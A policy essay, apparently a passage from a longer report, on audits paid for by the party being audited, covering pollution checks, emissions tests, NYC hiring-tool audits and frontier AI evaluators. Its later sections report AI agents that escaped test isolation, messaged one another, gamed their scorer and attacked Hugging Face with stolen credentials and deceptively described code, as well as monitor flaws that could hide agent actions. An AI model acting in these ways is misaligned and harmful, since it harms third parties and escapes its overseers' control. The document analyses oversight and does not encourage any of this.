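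Honest auditors seemed to earn more, even though a plant normally wants a low reading. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with a 12% higher audit fee, although with so few firms this could be due to chance. It was also associated with 22% fewer costly penalties for the client, such as closure orders or disconnected utilities. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the board that they complied, while dirtier plants mostly used inaccurate ones. The owner of a strong company has a similar reason to pay for a careful auditor before selling shares.

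This explanation requires the board to know which auditors were good, and its head said it did. But plants randomly assigned an accurate auditor also had fewer costly penalties, even though they had not chosen that auditor. The board may have been lenient towards any plant with a respected auditor, or accurate auditors may have given better advice on reducing pollution. The data cover only 17 firms, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

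The plants did choose different auditors, probably because they had different things to show or hide, not because only some could recognise careful work. If the board knew which auditors were accurate, the plants that hired them presumably knew too.

### Adoption after the trial

J-PAL, a research network that took part in the trial, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the board reformed its audit system in 2015 and issued guidelines requiring auditors to be assigned at random. 3ie, one of the trial's funders, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that auditors also get a predetermined fee, and that the findings informed discussions at the national level and among other Indian states' pollution boards.

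The statewide system's long-term success will depend heavily on whether someone keeps checking the auditors' work, because random assignment and a fixed fee don't give auditors a reason to take the measurements. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could also start colluding with auditors, which a two-year trial was too short to reveal. Rotating the back-checkers might help, for the reasons Tirole gave for moving civil servants between posts.

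Other kinds of audit may need longer assignments. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping a financial auditor with the same client for more than a year, because the auditor has to learn the client's books. An AI evaluator that needs months to learn a developer's systems would have the same problem, so proposals to pay such evaluators from a common pool would also have to specify how long each assignment lasts.

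### Drivers who look for a lenient test

In New York State, drivers take their cars to private garages and dealers for emissions tests. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere when Bennett, Pierce and colleagues did the study in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Stations can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing their cars. A satisfied customer is worth much more than the test fee, because most stations also do repairs. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost an estimated $2,200 a year.

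The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and stations with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose the customers they failed. About 93% of cars passed. After controlling for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage, each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a 0.089 percentage point higher pass rate (95% interval about 0.04 to 0.14).

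Since only 7% of cars fail, this means about one in 80 of those cars would pass instead. The first nearby rival seems to matter about three times as much as this average. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no station had had a rival that close. They also cite research in which badly maintained cars cause a large share of pollution, with the worst 5% of all cars producing half of all emissions.

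Pass rates could be higher in areas with many stations for innocent reasons, so the researchers looked for cases where competition should matter less. Having more stations nearby did not raise pass rates at stations that organisations such as utilities and police departments run only for their own vehicles. It also had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

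A quirk in the test provides stronger evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has been driven enough to detect faults again. The test allows two unset indicators in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so the trick works more easily on the older cars. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.25 points higher for the older cars and almost no difference for the newer ones.

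New stations responded more strongly to competition. Each nearby rival was associated with a pass rate 0.29 points higher at stations open for a year or less, compared with 0.07 points higher at established ones. A new monitoring company might likewise offer lenient reports to win its first clients, especially if a rule prevented it from charging less.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove that competition caused the higher pass rates, since owners decide where to open their stations. But the study helps answer a question that the Gujarat trial leaves open, which is whether fixed prices or enforcement can remove the pressure to be lenient when customers still choose the inspector. Neither removed it in New York, where drivers could choose the station and reward it with repair work. The state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010 and suspended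 or revoked the licences of 175 stations.

### Informed buyers who don't want accuracy

A driver who knows which stations are lenient is an informed buyer, but wants a careless test. The study didn't measure what drivers knew, and some who left a station after a failure may have thought it had made a mistake. Still, drivers can easily learn from other customers where cars pass. Drivers also breathe the air that the tests protect, but getting their own car passed greatly benefits them and adds very little to the pollution they breathe.

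This reverses the role of informed buyers in the worked model, where they kept vendors careful by leaving careless ones. Suppose they leave careful vendors for lenient ones instead. At a price of 7, a careful vendor earns 3 on each client it keeps, but it keeps only the uninformed share, 1 − λ. A lenient vendor keeps everyone and earns 6 − f on each, where f is the expected penalty per client for careless work. Staying careful therefore pays only if

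3(1 − λ) ≥ 6 − f, or f ≥ 3 + 3λ.

If vendors are assigned at random and clients can't leave, the penalty only has to match the 3 that a vendor saves by skimping, whatever the informed buyers want.

| Informed share of buyers | Informed buyers choose careful vendors | Informed buyers choose lenient vendors | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 25% | 2 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |

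*Expected penalty per client needed to keep a vendor careful, at a price of 7 and with uniform service.*

When half the buyers are informed and want leniency, random assignment cuts the necessary penalty from 4.5 to 3. If the informed buyers instead want careful work, it raises the penalty from 0 to 3, because they can no longer leave a careless vendor. Random assignment therefore works better when the buyers are polluting plants or drivers than when they are investors who pay for bond ratings themselves and want them to be accurate.

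The same organisation can belong in either column, depending on why it hires the firm. A hospital that hires a firm to watch its message-sorting agent wants to hear about dangerous faults before they harm a patient. If it needs a certificate to reassure regulators or win contracts, it may prefer an assessor that overlooks those faults. In both cases, its expertise would help it find a firm that suits its purpose.

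## Hiring-algorithm audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The term covers some of the software used to pick staff. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audited party chooses and pays the auditor, as under Gujarat's old pollution rules.

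The audited tools give candidates a score, rank, label or recommendation, for example by sorting CVs or estimating technical skills. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) requires employers to post a summary of the latest audit on the jobs section of their website and to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

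The parties have very different information. An employer has its own hiring records and knows how much weight it gives the tool, but may know little about how the software works. The supplier knows the software and may hold records from many employers. Applicants rely on the audit but don't choose the auditor or see its data. Without a notice, they may not know that software assessed them. They can ask for a different selection process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to offer one. DCWP sees only what employers post, unless it investigates.

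### Computing the impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. In DCWP's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 47.0/48.0, or about 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

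A ratio of 1 means equal rates. American federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 has no pass mark. DCWP's guidance doesn't require employers to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In another of DCWP's examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores "culture fit". An employer that published this figure could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might break other discrimination laws.

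The ratios are unstable for small groups. In the first example, only Native American women fall below 0.8, at 0.79, because the tool passed 7 of 17. If it had passed one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may also leave this ratio out, because the group makes up less than 2% of the data, the rule's threshold for exclusion. The summary must still give the group's size, its selection rate and a reason for the exclusion, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

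For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias among the top scorers, from whom employers often choose. A supplier may also pool records from several employers into one audit, which can hide bias, and each employer that contributed its own records may publish the result. The last four rows below use invented figures.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
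|---|---|---|---|
| DCWP's example | 667 of 1,390 | 555 of 1,181 | 0.98 |
| Scores above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Top 20 scores among the same applicants | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |
| One employer's own records | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| The same employer pooled with nine unbiased ones | 400 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

The employer in the fourth row could lawfully post the 0.95 from the fifth row. A woman applying there would then see a reassuring figure that mostly describes other companies.

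Missing records can also change the ratios. DCWP's first example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio for women would be 0.81 instead of 0.98. The summary must include the number of people left out, but not their outcomes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that employers can also exclude particular periods from the data if they disclose doing so.

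### Who may do the audit

DCWP requires an auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The auditor can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, it also can't have an employment relationship with the employer or the supplier, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a forbidden interest, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. The rule doesn't address the prospect of being hired again the next year, which gives an auditor the same reason to please its client that a company's accountants have.

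The rule sets no licence or training requirement for auditors. One submission in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* urged the department to set clear professional standards for them. Employers pay the fines under Local Law 144, so a careless auditor risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit from its client, but no penalty under the law.

In 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors about New York City's hiring-algorithm audits. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites their study on differing views of who counts as a legitimate auditor, and adds that auditors often struggle to get data. Interviews can reveal disagreements about legitimacy, but they can't establish how many published audits come from auditors who lack independence.

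### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The employer decides in the first instance whether its hiring software needs an audit. The council's law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reads this as covering an employer that relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, a recruiter's rating 40% and experience 20%, it needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule people, because the score doesn't outweigh the recruiter's rating. If it changes the weights to 41% for the score and 39% for the recruiter's rating, it needs an audit.

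The research institute Data & Society objected in its comment on the draft rule, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, that this definition was too narrow, because software usually sorts and scores applicants and people then make the final decision. The final rule does cover early screening, and in one of DCWP's examples, a tool that only sorts CVs and schedules interviews needs an audit. But an employer can still avoid the law by giving the tool slightly less weight, and outsiders can't see the weights. The law firm Proskauer told employers that a tool probably falls under the law only if its output is the only factor or the most significant one.

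### Few employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the disclosures of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with posted reports, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Most of the employers that complied buried the information among other disclosures or used jargon. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

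Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the count of 18 can't give a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many used a covered tool. The rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 did, but only 9% if 200 did. The employers' best defence is that the law doesn't require an audit if they don't use such tools or give them little weight. Some may also have stopped using the tools because of the law.

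An employer can avoid publishing a poor result in several ways. It can calculate the ratios itself before it hires an auditor, since the arithmetic is easy. It can then drop or repair the tool, which would help applicants, or reduce the tool's weight until the law no longer applies, which might help them very little. It can also break the law by continuing to use the tool and posting nothing. Or it can commission another audit and post that one, because the rule requires only the most recent.

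Publishing a poor ratio can be expensive for an employer, because it would help a rejected applicant's lawyer decide whom to sue. Since December 2025, New York State law has expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effect, even without intent to discriminate. A low ratio doesn't settle the case, since an employer can defend itself by showing that the tool is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory alternative would work.

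Suppose posting a bad result would add $100,000 to an employer's expected legal costs. A year of fines at $1,500 a day comes to $547,500, so not posting would cost less if the chance of incurring those fines were below about 18%. This calculation overstates the savings, because an employer that skips the audit can still face a discrimination claim and may find it harder to defend against.

Applicants could treat a missing audit as a bad sign if they knew that every employer used a covered tool, but an employer may publish nothing because it doesn't use one. Suppose 60 of 100 employers use no covered tool, 20 have good results and publish them, and 20 have poor results and hide them. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can infer only a 25% chance that the employer is hiding a poor one. If the city required employers without a covered tool to declare it, the 20 hiding poor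 results would stand out unless they lied, and a false declaration would be easier to prosecute than a missing audit.

None of this shows how often employers hide poor results. A researcher could look for a shortage of published ratios just below 0.8 and a cluster just above it, like the cluster of soot readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat. But suppliers that fixed their tools before the audit would produce the same pattern, so the researcher would also need to see the results that employers didn't post.

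### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The office interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures and called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. It also repeated one of DCWP's own reviews, which in effect checked the regulator's work.

DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. At the same companies, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Because these were unconfirmed and one company could have had several, the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI, a firm that sells bias audits, the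 32 came from lists of employers known to have published audits. Reviewing them therefore couldn't show how many other employers should have published an audit and didn't.

Three quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP also had little technical expertise and didn't consistently ask the city's technology office for help deciding whether the law covered a tool, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

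DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The shortage may well be real, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misrouted and applicants may not know that a tool assessed them. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

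The city has since given DCWP more capacity. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450 and create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October 2026, DCWP and two other agencies declared that a company can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The council has also ordered a study of how hiring tools affect employees. These steps make it easier to pursue employers, but they don't change who chooses the auditor. DCWP's largest recent settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay.

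### Price, rigour and private reviews

Two auditors who receive the same spreadsheet will calculate the same ratios. A careful auditor might also ask whether the supplier left out some rejected applicants, check how the employer recorded race, or test for bias by age or disability, which the law doesn't require. The published summary could look the same with or without this extra work, so an employer that wants only to satisfy the law has good reason to hire the cheaper auditor. Careful auditors may therefore find little demand for the extra work, but neither the website searches nor the Comptroller's review covered auditors' fees or the jobs they turned down, so they don't show whether careful auditors have lost business or left the market.

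Automation may push prices down further. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software from their company, Eticas.ai, that helps employers comply with the law. While building it, they found problems with the reliability of the data, the groups the law covers and the impact ratio itself. They have a commercial interest in more thorough audits, but the problems with pooled data and small groups are visible in DCWP's own rule.

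The market may also be concentrated. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, an anonymous web page, reports that a 2025 academic study found that three firms produced more than half of the published audits. Even if that is correct, those firms could have won the work through low prices, careful methods or good relations with software suppliers.

Suppliers may reduce any sorting between employers. In DCWP's example, the employer asks its supplier for an audit, and the supplier sends pooled data to the auditor. A large employer with its own statisticians and a small shop may then post the same report. If the large employer insists on careful work, the shop's applicants benefit too. But the large employer may prefer a lenient auditor, as many New York drivers prefer a lenient test station.

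Well-informed employers can also buy a second, private check. DLA Piper suggests having outside lawyers review an existing audit under legal privilege, which generally keeps their advice out of court. If the lawyers find a mistake and the employer commissions a better audit, applicants benefit. But the employer could give the tool less weight in hiring decisions until the law no longer applies, then remove the old audit summary six months later. Applicants would never learn what the lawyers had found.

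## Frontier AI evaluators chosen by the developers they examine

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, bring in outside evaluators to look for dangerous abilities and behaviour. As of September 2026, no law required them to, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The developer usually chooses the evaluator, as a New York employer chooses its bias auditor, but the developer has more control over the work. Anyone with the spreadsheet can calculate an impact ratio, whereas an evaluator examining an unreleased model needs the developer's permission to use it, read the training records and talk to the people who built it.

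For example, METR, a prominent evaluator, lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations in its *Featured Research*, 19 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their employees but uses significant free access to their models. Donors fund its work, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. CNBC (2026) put its full-time staff at fewer than 50 and its 2024 contributions at $13.6 million. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

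Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments for system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta.

Transluce is a nonprofit research group that examines AI systems and the tests developers run on them. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a client could gain or lose more from that relationship than its next contract.

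Irregular tests how well models can break into computer systems. OpenAI listed it as an outside tester, under its former name, Pattern Labs, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries. CNBC reported that it grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

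### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", who would work at least partly inside the company.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, after redactions |
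| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results, safety documents and researchers | Findings, but none on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

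Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor agents, but they haven't settled its scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

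Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same limit applies to redactions, although they can cover the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can tell readers how they affect its findings.

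A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. A naive reader may overlook the refusal, which a wary reader will treat as a warning.

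METR takes no payment, and press accounts of the agreements don't report whether OpenAI pays the other three evaluators. OpenAI described its general approach to external testing a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Stan Ventures, a marketing blog, reported that assessors under that approach received funding or subsidised computing, and that OpenAI said payment never depended on the results.

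Critics replied that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee couldn't report a problem to Apollo privately.

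Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they examined. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

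OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Developers also have security reasons for caution. They worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

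Some questions do require wide access, however. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities. A model may pass a test of whether it resists being shut down because its developer trained it to do well on that test. An evaluator can't discover this from the model's answers alone, but might by reading the training data.

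### Anthropic's evaluator and the White House Accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators before Altman did. In mid-September, the company announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. They would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

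Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. Accenture also has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. If the evaluation brought Accenture $5 million a year and the promotion agreement $50 million (both figures are invented), a harsh report could put $55 million at risk. METR has no such contract with OpenAI, but its access there is much narrower. Neither arrangement combines wide access with financial independence, although Anthropic has said it is discussing a pilot with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

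On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. It doesn't specify who chooses the evaluator, who pays or what the evaluator can see. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding"; thezvi notes in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* that they are voluntary.

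Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements would both satisfy this clause, but a much weaker arrangement might too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. The agreements appear to exceed what the Accord requires but fall short of what Altman promised.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

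OpenAI invited three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), to carry out the investigation reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both nonprofits. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They charged no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

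That sum is less than 0.6% of the $71 million that METR had just raised, so METR could have paid it, but only OpenAI could provide the transcripts. METR had no fee to lose, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that it needs good working relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They wrote that these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

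OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. In return, the investigators could warn readers at the top of the report if OpenAI had removed something important without an agreed description of what was missing. They reported no such removals beyond those noted in the text. OpenAI also suggested changes to the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them.

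The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI, mostly to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) pointed out that the same company therefore supplied the tool for the inquiry, was its subject and funded it. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators found no evidence that either AI had deliberately understated it.

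Readers of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, disagreed about how independent the inquiry was. One argued that the report shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and controlled future invitations. Another thought it was much better than relying on OpenAI's own account. Both can be right, because the report contains much that OpenAI might not have published by itself, but readers can't know how a fully independent team would have written it.

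METR and Redwood did a second job for OpenAI at about the same time, on different terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. A reader who trusts METR still has to find out which terms applied to each report.

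### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

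Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the men's account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

The two accounts could describe the same acts, since telling an evaluator too much may also break a confidentiality policy. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the employees shared and what the policy allowed. Even if OpenAI was justified, the remaining staff have reason to say less to evaluators, because misjudging what they may share could get them fired. This affects Apollo in particular, because it will use researchers' explanations as part of its evidence.

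### What each group can learn from a report

The developer's staff learn the most. The private version of the Hugging Face report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. Staff also know which documents the evaluators never asked for.

Some governments can compare a report with their own test results. American and British government institutes test OpenAI's systems directly, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The testing agreements are voluntary, so the governments also depend on the company's permission.

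A business customer can test a released model on its own work or consult benchmarks like those from Vals AI. It usually can't examine training data, unreleased models or the developer's internal monitoring. A bank with 100 AI engineers and a dentist with none read the same redacted documents on those subjects. The bank may notice more of what is missing, but it can't fill the gaps. In the earlier cases, much of the difference between informed and uninformed principals came from skill and time, but here access matters more than either.

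The public can easily read too much into a favourable finding. On 9 July, Apollo listed its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Two days later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't refute Apollo's finding, which was comparative and concerned a different kind of danger. GPT-5.6 Sol also played only a minor part in the attack. The main participant was an unreleased internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't query. But anyone who took Apollo's finding to mean that OpenAI had its agents under control would have been mistaken.

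Even when the right model was tested, the weight of a "no evidence" finding depends on how thorough the evaluation was. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the evaluation would detect the tendency 90% of the time, but only to about 6% if the evaluation was rushed and would detect it 40% of the time. Both evaluations could end with the same published sentence, so a reader who doesn't know how thorough the test was can't tell which figure applies.

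### One tester, three developers

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had exceeded the intended limits of hacking tests run by outside firms. OpenAI (2026) reported incidents that two of its testing partners had identified, and blamed the way the tests were configured and controlled, together with the growing abilities of recent models. ITPro attributed incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by Irregular.

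These three clients either didn't notice the problem in time or knew the set-up and misjudged what their models could do with it, even though they employ some of the world's most capable AI and security engineers and should have been unusually well-informed buyers. A client can know how to test a model without knowing how a vendor has configured its computers on a particular day. Finding that out requires an inspection, which the client may not think worthwhile if the vendor has a good reputation.

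A vendor's other clients can contribute to that good reputation without having checked anything. Suppose three clients would each have a 50% chance of finding a fault if they inspected the vendor's set-up. If all three inspected independently, there would be a 12.5% chance that they all missed it. If each assumes that another has looked, nobody inspects and the fault remains. Buyers in the worked model faced a similar problem, because each gained from checks that others paid for.

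The incidents are weak evidence about the quality of Irregular's measurements. A tester can measure a model's hacking ability accurately and still fail to contain the model. Irregular's clients may also have been right to think it the best firm available. The failures became known because they had visible effects outside the test. If a tester used questions that were too easy, the model would get a reassuring result and no outside organisation would complain.

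### Assurance levels and operating conditions

Two schemes are meant to make the quality of an evaluation visible to people who can't judge it themselves. The first comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

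A higher level requires deeper access to non-public information and so justifies more confidence in the result. A customer could ask for an audit at a certain level without understanding the tests, much as it might ask for a lock with a certain security rating. The levels could also stop a developer from using the word "audited" for both a week of testing and a year of inspection. But the levels mainly measure what an auditor could find. An auditor with full access can still skip the difficult work, so someone would have to check the auditor as well as the level.

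AVERI has also tried an access method with Google DeepMind that hides the evaluator's test prompts from Google, so the developer can't prepare its model for them. This method could become more useful as state laws begin to require audits.

The second scheme comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Its standard, AEF-1, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation and lists questions about how the evaluation was done and about conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily.

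SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, used AEF-1 to disclose the conditions of its work on OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1 calls for at least 20 business days in many cases. OpenAI agreed to five days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. A reader with no knowledge of biology can see that SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time, and a wary one can discount the result accordingly.

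But publishing the shortfall didn't prevent it. An evaluator that insisted on 20 days might have lost the job. Dave Kasten of Palisade told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The standard would have more force if every evaluator a developer might hire refused to work under worse conditions, or if customers refused to rely on reports that didn't meet it. A naive reader who sees only that an outside group tested the model learns nothing from the disclosure.

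The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Evaluators know best what conditions they need, but they also have an interest in standards their own work can meet.

### Lenient evaluators and competing teams

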